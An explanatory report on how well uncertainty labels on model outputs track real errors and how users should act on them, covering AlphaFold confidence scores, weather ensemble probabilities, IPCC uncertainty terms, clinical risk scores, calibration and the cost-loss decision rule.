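# Do users of machine-generated scientific data respect its uncertainty labels?

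## Uncertainty labels on predicted proteins, forecasts and risk scores

Much of the data that scientists, forecasters and doctors work with comes from computer models rather than instruments. A model can predict the shape of a protein that nobody has examined in a laboratory, next week's rainfall, or a patient's chance of a heart attack. Any of these values may be wrong, so whoever publishes them usually attaches an uncertainty label, which states how likely or how large an error is. The label is useful only if downstream users, the people and programs that use a value without having produced it, take it into account.

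The front page of the *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database* shows a protein that may shield the malaria parasite from the immune system. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) runs this public collection of predicted proteins with Google DeepMind. The protein's label is a mean pLDDT of 85.57 out of 100, and colours on its own page mark which stretches score well and which score badly. A weather app gives a 30% chance of rain on Tuesday. A doctor enters a patient's age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking history into a calculator and gets a 12% risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years.

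These numbers look alike but are different kinds of quantity. The 85.57 is not a probability. The 30% is the probability of a specified amount of rain at a specified place. The 12% is also a probability, but it is the whole output rather than a label on another value.

### Predicted protein structures

A protein is a chain of amino acids, or residues, that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory is slow and sometimes impossible, but the sequence of residues is easy to obtain. Structure prediction is the attempt to compute the shape from the sequence.

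AlphaFold2, Google DeepMind's system, first searches databases for a protein's evolutionary relatives, as Agarwal and McShan explain in *The power and pitfalls of AlphaFold2 for structure prediction*. Positions that tend to mutate together across the relatives are probably close to each other in space. A neural network combines this evidence with a table of which residues are likely to be neighbours, and another module turns the result into coordinates. The program repeats the process several times to refine them. It also produces two sets of error estimates, pLDDT and PAE.

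pLDDT stands for "predicted local distance difference test". The test checks whether the distances between a residue and its neighbours in a model match those in an experimental structure. *AlphaFold Error Estimates* (Goddard, 2022) gives the size of the neighbourhood as 15 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-millionth of a millimetre). Most proteins have no experimental structure, so AlphaFold predicts the test's result. A pLDDT of 80 is therefore a predicted test score of 80, not an 80% chance that the residue is in the right place.

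The database sorts the scores into four bands. The descriptions below follow *pLDDT*, a page of EMBL-EBI's online course. The backbone is the repeating part of the chain, and the side chains are the parts that differ between amino acids.

| pLDDT | Database's term | What it usually means |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | very high | backbone and side chains both accurate |
| 70 to 90 | confident | backbone correct, some side chains misplaced |
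| 50 to 70 | low | backbone doubtful |
| below 50 | very low | no fixed shape, or too little information to predict one |

The cut-off that matters depends on the use. A score of 75 is enough for learning a protein's general fold, but fitting a drug molecule into a pocket requires the side chains, and so scores above 90. Agarwal and McShan warn users not to read biological meaning into regions that score below 70.

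AlphaFold's lowest confidence band does not distinguish between stretches of protein that are naturally floppy, with no single shape, and stretches that have a shape AlphaFold lacked the information to find. For the floppy stretches, a low score is correct. A high score does not show the conditions under which a shape exists. For example, AlphaFold confidently predicts a helix in the protein 4E-BP2, but in nature the helix forms only when the protein binds to a partner.

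The predicted aligned error (PAE) measures confidence in the relative positions of residues, which pLDDT does not cover. EMBL-EBI's *PAE* defines it as the expected error, in ångströms, in the position of residue X when the predicted and true structures are aligned on residue Y. Because each pair of residues has its own values, a protein of 800 residues has 640,000 PAE values, compared with 800 pLDDT scores. The database shows them in a square plot, where darker green means a smaller error. Values range from 0 to about 35, and Goddard treats anything under 5 between two parts of a protein as a confident placement.

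A protein can do well on pLDDT and badly on PAE because many proteins consist of several compact units, called domains, joined by flexible linkers. pLDDT assesses a residue only against its surroundings, which mostly belong to the same domain, so it can be high even when the domains' relative positions are unknown. Agarwal and McShan give the example of oxysterol-binding protein 1, where three of the four labelled regions score high or very high on pLDDT, but the PAE plot shows low confidence in how all four sit relative to one another. In another protein, which helps to control the response to DNA damage, two domains appear side by side in the predicted structure, but according to EMBL-EBI their relative positions are essentially random.

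The reverse combination, a low pLDDT with a low PAE, is much less common. A disordered stretch with a low pLDDT will usually also have a high PAE, since its position relative to the rest of the structure is undefined. So the typical trap is a structure whose parts all look reliable but are arranged arbitrarily.

### What the AlphaFold Database holds in 2026

By September 2026 the AlphaFold database offered over 260 million predictions. EMBL's press release *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database* (March 2026) reports that it has had 3.4 million users, while *AlphaFold Protein Structure Database 2025* (Bertoni, Tsenkov and colleagues, 2025) gives 4.5 million. In the design described in the 2025 paper, an entry's summary page shows the model in the centre, coloured by pLDDT, and the PAE plot is on a tab about domains. A visitor who looks only at the model sees pLDDT, the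 local score, but not PAE, which would warn of a misplaced domain.

The largest addition of 2026 is complexes, meaning proteins bound to each other. A user needs to know whether the two chains bind at all, and whether they bind in the way the picture shows. Neither pLDDT nor the PAE within one chain can settle this. Han, Tsenkov and colleagues, in *AlphaFold Database expands to proteome-scale quaternary structures*, predicted about 23.4 million homodimers (two copies of the same protein) and 7.6 million heterodimers (two different proteins). They scored the contact between the chains with ipSAE, which they computed from the PAE values across the two chains. The result can depend on which chain the calculation starts from, so they kept the lower of the two values.

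A homodimer entered the database as "high-confidence" if it had an ipSAE of at least 0.6, an average pLDDT of at least 70, and no more than 10 backbone collisions. About 1.75 million passed, roughly 7% of the total. In a test set of 1,968 known homodimers and 2,211 proteins known to be single chains, 86% of the structures above the ipSAE cut-off were real homodimers, and 66% of the real homodimers scored above it. EMBL planned to offer another 18 million lower-confidence homodimers only as a list and for bulk download.

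The website then sorts the accepted complexes again to help less expert users. It labels an ipSAE of 0.8 or more "very high-confidence", 0.7 to 0.8 "confident", and 0.6 to 0.7 "low-confidence". As a result, about 343,000 complexes, roughly a fifth of the set, are "high-confidence" in the paper and the press release but "low-confidence" on their own pages. Both labels are defensible, because these complexes ranked above 93% of the predictions but still have a mediocre ipSAE. But a user who sees only one label will be misled about either the ranking or the ipSAE.

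About 57,000 heterodimers pass the same thresholds, but Han and colleagues call them only tentatively high-confidence because the thresholds seem to favour pairs that resemble homodimers. In September 2026 the database added 5,279 heterodimers and over 7,000 homodimers from viruses. That month EMBL-EBI also held a webinar, *Confidence metrics used in the AlphaFold Database multimers*, on five scores for complexes, whereas users had two labels to learn for a single protein. Disordered regions can distort one of the five, ipTM.

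### How an ensemble becomes a probability

A weather model computes a forecast from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere. The estimate is never exact, and the atmosphere is chaotic, so small errors at the start can grow into large ones within days. Forecasters therefore run the model many times with slightly different starting conditions to produce a set of forecasts called an ensemble. According to its *Fact sheet* on the method, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs 51 forecasts, one from the best available data and 50 with small changes to the starting conditions and to the model itself. The weather that week is fairly predictable only if the 51 forecasts stay close together.

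Forecasters get a probability by counting how many forecast runs show an event. In an example from the Met Office, Britain's national weather service, six of 24 runs have more than 5 mm of rain at a particular place and time, which gives a 25% chance.

When the probability is a simple count of 51 runs, each run moves it by about two percentage points, and an event that occurs in none of them is still possible. ECMWF's *Consideration of Probability*, in its user guide, suggests giving such an event a probability of 1 or 2% rather than zero. According to the guide, raw counts also tend to make low probabilities too low and high ones too high, though statistical correction against past observations can improve them. The percentage also doesn't show why the forecast is uncertain. A 25% chance of more than 5 mm may mean scattered showers, any of which could miss, or a broad band of rain that may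 not arrive in time.

In the United States, a 30% chance of rain means a 30% chance that at least 0.01 inch (about a quarter of a millimetre) will fall at any given point in the forecast area during a stated period. Government forecasters introduced these probabilities nationwide in 1966, and their meaning has been fixed since then, according to the American Meteorological Society's *probability of precipitation (POP)*. The period can be anything from one to 12 hours, according to the National Weather Service's *What Does Probability of Precipitation Mean?*. Live Science explains that the figure does not mean rain will fall for 30% of the day or over 30% of the city. The figure also doesn't indicate how heavy the rain will be.

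The probability of rain depends on the place and period it covers. ECMWF's guide contrasts a 10% chance of heavy rain at Brussels Airport with a 70% chance of it somewhere in Belgium; both could come from the same ensemble. Similarly, if the chance of rain is 40% in the morning and 20% in the afternoon, the chance of rain at some point in the day depends on how the two are related. It is 52% (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) if they are independent, 40% if afternoon rain comes only after morning rain, and 60% if it never rains in both. A user who has only the two percentages cannot tell which is right, but someone with the separate ensemble runs can count how many have rain at any time that day.

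### The IPCC's two scales

Climate scientists also use ensembles, but they report many of their conclusions to governments in words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, has its authors choose the words that express uncertainty from two scales. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out both.

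The likelihood scale translates probabilities into fixed terms:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| virtually certain | 99–100% |
| extremely likely | 95–100% |
| very likely | 90–100% |
| likely | 66–100% |
| more likely than not | above 50% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% |
| unlikely | 0–33% |
| very unlikely | 0–10% |
| extremely unlikely | 0–5% |
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap on purpose. "Likely" covers probabilities from 66 to 100%, not 66 to 90%, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". "About as likely as not" means the probability is near the middle of the scale, and Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid using it to express a lack of knowledge.

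The confidence scale measures how well supported a finding is. Authors judge how strong the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how much it agrees (low, medium or high), then use both judgments to choose one of five levels, from very low to very high. These levels don't correspond to percentages, and the guidance states that "Confidence should not be interpreted probabilistically". This warning was needed because the instructions for the previous report had defined the same words numerically. The 2010 note removed those definitions.

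Authors who state a likelihood may also leave out the confidence level if it is high or very high. Only readers who know this rule will understand that "very likely" on its own implies high or very high confidence.

The IPCC kept the same terms and ranges for its sixth report. The seventh is still in draft, and the IPCC (2026) invited experts to review the first version of its physical-science volume between August and October. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of how authors applied the scales in three special reports, notes complaints that authors had used them inconsistently and that the distinctions between them remain unclear.

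### Risk scores and the intervals around them

A risk score is a model's estimate of the probability that a patient has, or will have, a given outcome. To produce one, researchers typically follow a large group of people, record who falls ill, and fit an equation that relates illness to age, blood pressure and other factors. A ten-year cardiovascular risk of 12% means that about 12 in 100 people with the same inputs will have a heart attack or stroke within ten years, but a doctor can't tell from the score which of them will.

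The score already expresses uncertainty about what will happen to the patient. But the 12% is also an estimate that may be off, and an uncertainty interval expresses this. In the simplest case, the 12% comes from counting that 36 of 300 similar patients had a heart attack or stroke. The usual approximation for a 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of patients. Here it gives 8.3% to 15.7%. If the figure came from 3,600 of 30,000 patients, the interval would be 11.6% to 12.4%.

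The calculator would show 12% whether the study was the larger or the smaller one, since most risk scores reach the doctor without an interval. A doctor who prescribes a drug to everyone above 10% might want to know that, with the smaller study, the true risk could well be below 10%. Real scores come from equations rather than a simple count, so their intervals are also wider for patients who differ from most of the people in the original study. These intervals don't account for the possibility that the study was done on the wrong population.

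The IPCC similarly uses two scales, a likelihood scale for the outcome and a confidence scale for the basis of the judgement. pLDDT scores and ensemble probabilities normally come without a label showing how reliable they are.

### Calibration

All of these labels are worth respecting only if they are roughly right. For probabilities the standard is calibration, which means that stated and observed frequencies agree. Of all the days on which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70%. (Meteorologists usually call this reliability.) Here are two invented forecasters over the same number of days:

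| Stated chance of rain | Days with that forecast | Rainy days, calibrated forecaster | Rainy days, overconfident forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 40 |
| 30% | 100 | 30 | 38 |
| 70% | 100 | 70 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 45 | 38 |

Events that an overconfident forecaster rates at 10% might, for example, happen 20% of the time, and those rated at 90% only 76% of the time. ECMWF warns of this pattern in raw ensemble counts. Users who knew about it could correct for it with a table of how often events happened at each forecast probability, but few keep one.

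A forecaster's calibration can't be judged from a single day. It should rain after about 30% of a calibrated forecaster's 30% forecasts, so rain after one of them is not a mistake. A calibrated forecast can still be useless. It rained on 165 of the calibrated forecaster's 450 days, so a colleague who forecast a 37% chance of rain every day would also have been calibrated, without helping anyone tell which days were more likely to be wet. In its fact sheet, ECMWF therefore asks for forecasts that are sharp as well as reliable, meaning that their range of outcomes is as narrow as the facts allow.

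A similar check works for the protein scores. pLDDT is a predicted score, so one tests whether residues with a pLDDT of 80 score 80 on average against experimental structures. For PAE, one compares predicted and actual errors in ångströms. The IPCC's confidence levels are not defined numerically, so nobody can check them this way.

### What it takes to respect a label

A user who respects an uncertainty label reads it, understands it, adjusts their actions by the right amount, and passes it on with the value. People can do any one of these and still fail to do the next.

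A biologist who downloads a protein's predicted coordinates without opening the PAE plot has not read the uncertainty label. Someone who thinks a 30% chance of rain means rain over 30% of the city has read the label but misunderstood it. So has someone who takes the 30% as a forecast of a dry day, a deterministic reading that turns a probability into a single definite prediction. For a program, reading the label means loading the field that contains the score, and the nearest equivalent to understanding it is the programmer having interpreted that field correctly.

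It is harder for an observer to judge whether users act on an uncertainty label, because the right response is sometimes to change nothing. A biologist who needs only the fold of one well-scored domain loses nothing by ignoring the domains' relative positions. Given a 20% chance of frost, a farmer whose crop can tolerate a little may sensibly do nothing while a neighbour covers seedlings, and neither has disregarded the forecast.

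Passing on uncertainty labels matters because most values have more than one user. A biologist may rightly discard every residue with a confidence score below 70 but then publish a figure in uniform grey, so the next reader cannot tell which parts were doubtful.

We need to keep these apart because researchers can rarely observe more than one or two of them at once. When an experimenter shows volunteers a forecast and asks what it means, they are made to read it, so their answers are evidence only of understanding. If the volunteers must also decide whether to pay for frost protection, their choices are evidence of how people act, though still with a label they could hardly overlook. Surveys cover people's real work but depend on what they remember and are willing to admit. Published papers and data files show what people passed on, but much less about the rest, since someone who studied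 a PAE plot closely may still leave it out of the paper.

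## How closely the labels track real errors

Researchers check uncertainty labels against what turned out to be true, such as a crystal structure, the next week's weather or a patient's outcome. Most labels track real errors fairly well in the cases their makers had in mind but often do worse in others, and users can't tell this from the label.

### Single proteins

Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared AlphaFold 2's predictions with data from X-ray crystallography. Crystallographers use such data to compute a map of electron density, then fit a model of the protein into the map. Either the prediction or the published model could be wrong where they differ, so the team computed 102 maps without using the published models and checked both against them. The published models fitted much better, with an average correlation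 of 0.86 against 0.56 for the predictions, which suggests that the prediction is usually the one that is wrong when the two disagree.

The team also measured how far each residue lay from its place in the published model:

| pLDDT | Median error | Share off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80 to 90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70 to 80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| *two crystal structures of one protein* | *0.3 Å* | *5%* |

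The last row is a baseline for comparison. Proteins flex, so even two good experiments on the same protein give slightly different results when it has crystallised in different ways.

pLDDT puts the errors in the right order, and a typical residue with a score above 90 is close to where it should be. But one in ten is off by more than 2 Å, which is enough to ruin an attempt to fit a drug molecule. The figures for the lower bands are shakier, because 86% of the residues in this sample scored above 90 and only 4% scored below 80. Among human proteins as a whole, only 36% of residues score above 90.

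Part of the error comes from misplaced domains, which pLDDT doesn't cover. Terwilliger and colleagues aligned whole chains, so a correctly predicted domain at the wrong angle counted as an error. When they smoothly bent each prediction towards the published model to remove such shifts, the median deviation fell from 1.0 to 0.4 Å. Pairs of crystal structures also differed by a median of 0.4 Å after the same treatment.

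Predicted side chains differed from the published structures more than paired crystal structures differed from each other, even after the team corrected for differences in the backbone. Among residues scoring 70 or more, 20% of predicted side chains had a clearly different arrangement from the published one, and at least 7% were incompatible with the X-ray data. For pairs of crystal structures, the figures were 6% and 2%. Predictions were no more accurate for residues that matter to a protein's function. Of the 733 that the original papers discussed by name, 53 (7%) were incompatible with the X-ray data.

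pLDDT is still a reasonable label despite these errors. In its own tests, Google DeepMind had found the score unbiased, meaning as likely to be too low as too high, and had predicted side-chain errors at about this rate. Readers overinterpret the score if they take "very high confidence" to mean that every atom is in place.

Edmunds, Genc and McGuffin (2024), in *Benchmarking of AlphaFold2 accuracy self-estimates as indicators of empirical model quality*, found a similar result for proteins from CASP15, a contest in which groups predict structures before anyone has published them. Across 490 models of single proteins, average pLDDT had a correlation of 0.97 with the score it predicts. If anything, pLDDT was slightly too low. Both studies tested AlphaFold 2, which also produced the single-protein entries in the AlphaFold database, so their results apply directly to most of what the database's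 users download.

### Proteins bound to each other

For complexes, Edmunds and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.67 between pLDDT and the observed score. pLDDT overrated bad models the most, in one case by 74 points out of 100. Some of the general overestimate arises because the observed score for complexes counts all atoms, while AlphaFold 2's pLDDT counts only the central carbons. But that can't explain a gap of 74 points, and users need the label mainly to identify bad models.

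Newer scores rate the predicted contact between the chains. One of them, ipTM, runs from 0 to 1. In *Calibrating AlphaFold confidence scores for interface quality*, Sagadinov, Viliuga and Elofsson (2026) tested whether ipTM can be read as a probability, with 0.8 meaning an 80% chance that the complex is right. They used 62,681 AlphaFold 3 models of antibodies bound to their targets and graded each with DockQ, a standard measure of how closely a predicted contact matches the real one. A DockQ score of 0.23 is acceptable and 0.80 is high quality.

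ipTM was excellent at ranking models, scoring a passing model above a failing one about 93% of the time, but it was a poor estimate of the probability that a model would pass. It differed from the actual success rate by an average of 15 percentage points for acceptable quality and 33 points for high quality. A single score could not have matched both success rates, because far fewer models pass the stricter test.

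A simple conversion from ipTM to pass rate shrank the gaps to 3 points and 1 point. To build it, one calculates what share of models of known quality passed at each ipTM level, then smooths the shares so that they never fall as the score rises.

The conversion doesn't carry over reliably to other sets of complexes. Sagadinov and colleagues fitted one to a general set of complexes from AlphaFold-Multimer, the version of AlphaFold 2 for complexes, and applied it to 304 complexes in the AlphaFold database whose structures experiments had already determined. For acceptable quality, the converted scores were slightly worse than raw ipTM, with a gap of 12 points compared with 10 for the raw scores. They were clearly worse for medium quality, at 16 points compared with 9, but much better for high quality. A new conversion needed only about 30 known structures from the database to beat the raw score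 on this measure.

The database sorts its complexes by ipSAE, which ranked these 304 better than ipTM did. But ipSAE isn't a probability either. Sagadinov and colleagues took the higher of its two values for each complex, whereas the database takes the lower, and found gaps of 8 to 21 points.

Drug designers also predict the structures of complexes in which a small molecule glues two proteins together. Gao, He and colleagues (*CONFIDE*, 2025) tested AlphaFold 3-style predictors on such complexes and found a correlation of only 0.42 between pLDDT and accuracy. They were promoting a rival score, which reached 0.73, so they had some reason to pick cases where pLDDT performs poorly.

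### Disordered regions and mutations

Most disordered, or floppy, stretches of protein correctly get a low pLDDT. But AlphaFold 2 gives scores of 70 or more to about 14% of the residues that a standard program classes as disordered in human proteins. Where experiments have confirmed the disorder, the share is nearly 30%. As with 4E-BP2, AlphaFold tends to predict the shape that many of these stretches take on when they bind a partner.

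Other cases are plain errors. Sarti and Cazals (2026), in *Fold or flop*, describe helices of 100 to 300 residues, often with sharp bends, that AlphaFold 2 produces where no such structure is plausible, frequently with confidence scores above 70. AlphaFold 3 may not have solved the problem. Gopalan and Narayanan (2025), in *Hallucinations in AlphaFold 3 for Intrinsically Disordered Proteins*, compared its output for only 72 proteins with a database of disordered proteins and judged that it had wrongly predicted order or disorder in 22% of residues.

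Low scores can also understate a prediction's accuracy. Williams and colleagues (2025) sorted the regions scoring below 70 by their geometry in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures*. Some regions consist of wide loops that no real protein could form, which they call "barbed wire". Others pack together like an ordinary folded protein, and a few of these are nearly correct. For example, in a complex that helps cells start making proteins, two parts with low or very low scores closely matched the experimental structure, and a user who deleted everything below 70 would lose both.

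Nobody knows how common such cases are. Williams and colleagues found 551 human proteins with a well-packed, low-scoring stretch of at least 30 residues, but only 35 had an experimental structure covering enough of the low-scoring part to check, partly because the proteins that are easy to study in the laboratory are also those that AlphaFold 2 predicts with high scores. There are signs that AlphaFold 3 scores the nearly correct regions higher, but a systematic check isn't yet possible because no collection of its predictions covers whole organisms.

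Mutations are a harder test. Biologists often want to know how replacing one residue changes a protein, since a single replacement can cause disease. Liu, Calabrese and O'Hern (2026), in *Towards Accurate Prediction of Mutation-Induced Changes in Protein Structure*, collected crystal structures for 6,967 pairs of normal and mutant proteins. Each normal protein had at least five structures, so the team could separate the effect of the mutation from ordinary variation between experiments. They then compared the real change around the mutated residue with the change AlphaFold 3 predicted.

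The correlation was 0.55 over all mutations and about 0.2 for those with the largest effects. AlphaFold 3 tended to predict a structure close to that of the normal protein. Keeping only predictions with a pLDDT of 90 or more did not improve the result for the large effects. Boltz-2, a later and similar model, did about as badly.

The definition of the score helps to explain why. *Emerging frontiers in protein structure prediction following the AlphaFold revolution* describes the test behind pLDDT, which checks whether distances between atoms are right to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å and averages the four results. If a mutation shifts its neighbours by 0.4 Å, a prediction that misses the shift entirely loses no points on this test. Missing a larger shift does lower the score, but a few misplaced distances among many correct ones may not lower it by much.

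### Weather and climate ensembles

Weather forecasters learn within days whether they were right, so they can check their labels thousands of times a year. For a single event, such as more than 5 mm of rain, they use a reliability diagram, which plots how often the event happened against the stated probability. A calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Recent papers on AI ensembles rely heavily on a coarser check, which compares an ensemble's spread with its error.

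The real weather should look like one more member of the ensemble. If the ensemble's M members and the real weather all vary around the same average with variance σ², the squared error of the ensemble mean should average σ² + σ²/M. The first term is the scatter of the weather itself, and the second is the error from estimating the average with only M members. With 50 members, the typical error should be just 1% larger than the spread. A ratio of spread to error well below 1 therefore means that the ensemble is too narrow and its users will be too sure of the forecast.

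The spread of ECMWF's conventional ensemble mostly matches its error. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) reports a ratio within a few percent of 1 from the third day onwards for five of six variables. The exception is temperature near the ground, where the spread on the first day is about twice the error. At such short range, the ratios change when one checks the forecasts against ECMWF's own estimate of the weather instead of a separate reconstruction. The paper's own AI ensemble has an average ratio of 0.96 or 0.97 over ten days for most variables.

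Other AI ensembles vary a good deal:

- *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 for the model of that name, which is slightly too narrow from about the first day to the eighth. It finds Google DeepMind's GenCast mostly too wide.
- *U-Cast* (2026) places GenCast among the better-spread models, which is compatible with its being a little too wide. U-Cast itself is too narrow for pressure and wind in the earlier part of the forecast.
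- *HRRRCast* (2025), on a regional model, gives an average ratio of 0.6, so real errors are about 1.7 times as large as the spread suggests.

How well an ensemble's spread matches its error depends heavily on how its makers produce the variation. *Stochastically Perturbed Weights* (2026) creates ensembles from single-forecast AI models by randomly changing the models' internal numbers. After ten days, one model's ensemble had 3.2 times as much spread as error, while another's had only 0.66 times as much. A user can't assume that the range from an AI ensemble is as trustworthy as ECMWF's just because it comes in the same format.

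Even a ratio of 1 between spread and error doesn't prove that an ensemble is reliable. The ensemble could be too wide on calm days and too narrow before storms, and the two faults could cancel out in the average. *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?* (2025) presents unreliable forecasts that pass this check and another common one, which tests whether the observation falls equally often in each gap between the sorted members. In another example, the spread was smaller than the error, yet the right correction made the ensemble narrower. The forecasts had departed too far from normal, and pulling every member back reduced the error by more than it reduced the spread.

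Climate projections are harder to check. One recent method uses AI to add local detail to the output of a climate model that needs little computing power. *High-Resolution Climate Projections Using Diffusion-Based Downscaling of a Lightweight Climate Emulator* (2026) tested two versions of the method and concluded that neither was well calibrated. With input from the climate model, the ratio of spread to error was 0.23 for one component of the wind in both versions and 0.11 for temperature in one of them, which means the errors were four to nine times as large as the spread.

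A collection of climate models from different institutes contains whatever each institute has built, often with code and assumptions borrowed from others. The models aren't chosen to represent expected errors, as ECMWF's 50 variations are, and better tuning of each model wouldn't fix that. Suppose 10 of 20 models project more than 3°C of warming, and six of those ten are versions of a single model. Counting that model once lowers the share from 50% to 33%, without any new evidence about the climate. All the models may also share an error, and some recent ones project faster warming than other evidence supports.

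No one can use experience to correct the share of climate models that agree, as forecasters do with chances of rain, because this century's warming will happen only once. Past warming offers a partial check, but the people who build the models already know how much occurred. The share that agree is useful information about the models, but turning it into a probability takes further judgement about how far to trust them.

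### Risk scores in new hospitals and for single patients

A risk score that is well calibrated where researchers developed it can be badly calibrated at another hospital. Patients there may be sicker in ways that the score's inputs don't capture. If this doubles everyone's odds of a bad outcome, a stated risk of 10% corresponds to an actual risk of 18%, 20% to 33%, and 50% to 67%. The score still ranks patients in the same order, so checking only the ranking would not reveal the error.

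Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, give a real example of a similar size, in which a model of breast cancer recurrence within five years was applied to new patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 20%, the actual risk was probably between 25% and 45%. Predictions of 80% were roughly right. The mismatch at 20% could be due to chance or to differences between the new patients and the original ones. A model can also become worse at ranking patients by risk, as researchers found with the sepsis model from Epic, an American medical records company.

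Often nobody has checked how closely the labels track real errors. *Machine learning for predicting acute lung injury after trauma*, a 2026 review of 14 studies, found that many lacked a robust test on outside data or a calibration check. Riley and colleagues cite a review that judged 545 of 606 models for Covid-19 patients to be at high risk of bias, so their reported accuracy is probably too high.

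Calibration also describes groups, but a doctor usually has to assess one patient. Two models can each be calibrated across a hospital and still give the same person quite different risks. Riley and colleagues illustrate the uncertainty with CRASH, an online calculator for traumatic brain injury. For an invented 54-year-old patient, it gives a 59% risk of death or severe disability at six months, with a 95% interval from 47.7% to 69.3%. The outlook is poor even at the lower end of that range. IMPACT, another calculator for the same injury, gives no interval.

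Intervals can be far wider. Riley and colleagues built two models of the risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, one using data from 40,830 patients and the other using a random 500 of them. To see how much each model depended on which patients were in the data, they drew new samples from the same patients, allowing repeats, and refitted the model 10,000 times. For one person, the model built from 500 patients estimated a 24% risk, with an interval from about 8% to 58%.

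Instability is a common problem in clinical prediction models. In an earlier paper, *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, Riley and Collins call it "often severe" in individual predictions. Group averages can vary too. In their simulation, estimates of one subgroup's average risk mostly ranged from 10% to 30% across models built from different samples of 100 people.

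Taking the uncertainty into account can shift the estimate. In another of Riley and colleagues' examples, a model's formula puts a man's risk of prostate cancer at 5.1%, but the average over the refitted versions of the model is 4.7%. He has decided to have a biopsy if the risk is 5% or more, so he would have one based on the first estimate but not the second.

### Wrong labels and misapplied ones

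A label that fails a check may be wrong, or it may correctly describe something other than what the user wants to know. HRRRCast's spread is wrong because it should match the model's errors and is too small. Its developers plan to add more variation. For its new patients, the breast cancer model's 20% is probably wrong too, and someone with enough local records could correct it.

ipTM estimates whether the chains in a predicted complex are in the right arrangement, but some antibody designers use it to guess how strongly an antibody binds. A correctly arranged pair can still bind weakly. *A Comprehensive Benchmark of Computational Models for Antibody–Antigen Binding Affinity* (2025) compared ipTM with laboratory measurements of binding and found average correlations of −0.02 for AlphaFold 3, 0.13 for Boltz-2 and 0.07 for ESMFold2. Recalibration wouldn't help, because a table that converted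 AlphaFold 3's ipTM into binding strength would have to give nearly the same answer for every antibody. A biologist makes the same mistake by relying on a pLDDT of 95 to judge whether AlphaFold has captured the effect of a mutation.

Some misapplied labels can be corrected. CRASH estimates a patient's condition at six months, but families also want to know about the years after that. *Performance of CRASH and IMPACT Prognostic Models for Traumatic Brain Injury* tested both calculators at 12 and 24 months in patients with severe injuries. Both still ranked patients about as well as before, but CRASH's percentages no longer matched the actual outcomes. The paper advises against routine use of either calculator, partly because they explain less than a quarter of the variation in outcomes. But because the ranking is still about as accurate, a hospital with its own 12-month records could probably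 recalibrate the percentages.

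## What a well-informed user would do with a label

Judging whether a user respected a label requires knowing what the user should have done with it. Decision theory gives an exact answer for a single yes-or-no decision. The problem is harder for a researcher who feeds thousands of predictions into a statistical analysis, because small errors in the predictions can add up to a large error in the result.

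### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a fruit grower can protect a crop for one night at a cost C. If the grower doesn't and a frost comes, the damage is L. The forecast gives a probability p of frost. Protecting costs C whatever happens. Not protecting costs nothing on a mild night and L on a freezing one, which averages p × L over many such nights. Protecting is therefore cheaper when C < p × L, or in other words when

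p > C / L

This is the cost-loss rule, and C/L is the grower's decision threshold. Strictly speaking, L is the loss that protection would prevent. If heaters save only half the crop, L is halved and the threshold doubles.

If protection costs 1,000 and a frost costs 8,000, the threshold for protecting is a 12.5% chance of frost. Over 100 nights, a calibrated forecaster gives a 5% chance of frost on 60 nights, 20% on 25 and 60% on 15. Frost then comes on about 3, 5 and 9 of those nights respectively, or about 17 in all.

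| Policy | Nights protected | Frosts on unprotected nights | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| never protect | 0 | 17 | 136,000 |
| always protect | 100 | 0 | 100,000 |
| protect above 12.5% | 40 | 3 | 64,000 |
| protect above 50% | 15 | 8 | 79,000 |
| know every frost in advance | 17 | 0 | 17,000 |

Without a forecast, the grower's best policy is to protect every night. Compared with protecting every night, following the rule saves 36,000, or 43% of what perfect knowledge would save.

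A grower who takes a 20% chance of frost to mean "no frost" will protect the crop only when the chance is above 50%. This saves 25,000 on protection but leaves the crop exposed to five frosts that cost 40,000, so the grower ends up 15,000 worse off than one who follows the rule. The rule-following grower protects in vain on 26 of 40 nights, and a neighbour who saw only those nights might think the grower was overreacting.

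Many real thresholds are low. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, lists estimates of 2 to 5% for orchards, 3% for drying raisins, 1 to 12% for deciding how much fuel an aircraft carries, and 12.5% for gritting roads in winter. These users should often act even when the event probably won't happen, so a yes-or-no forecast serves them badly. Richardson found that ECMWF's single forecast of rain five days ahead had no value for users with thresholds below about 20% or above 60%. The ensemble's probabilities helped a much wider range of users, because each could act at their own threshold.

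A doctor who treats patients whose risk is above 10% applies the same kind of rule, with harms and benefits instead of money. Psychologists who study weather decisions in the laboratory often set the costs themselves so that they know which choice is best.

A user has to convert a pLDDT score into a probability before applying the rule. Terwilliger and colleagues found that 10% of residues scoring above 90 were more than 2 Å out of place, as were 22% of those scoring 80 to 90, and these rates can serve as rough probabilities. Suppose a drug project depends on the position of one residue. An experiment to check it costs 15,000, and designing a drug around a misplaced residue would waste 100,000. Checking is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 15%, so the designer should check a residue that scores 85 but can trust one that scores 95.

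### Users who can't afford a bad run

The cost-loss rule minimises the average cost, which suits someone who faces the same decision many times and can survive the bad years. The US National Research Council's *Completing the Forecast* (2006) gives the example of a shop that orders winter coats. The order that maximises average profit may bankrupt the shop in one very warm winter.

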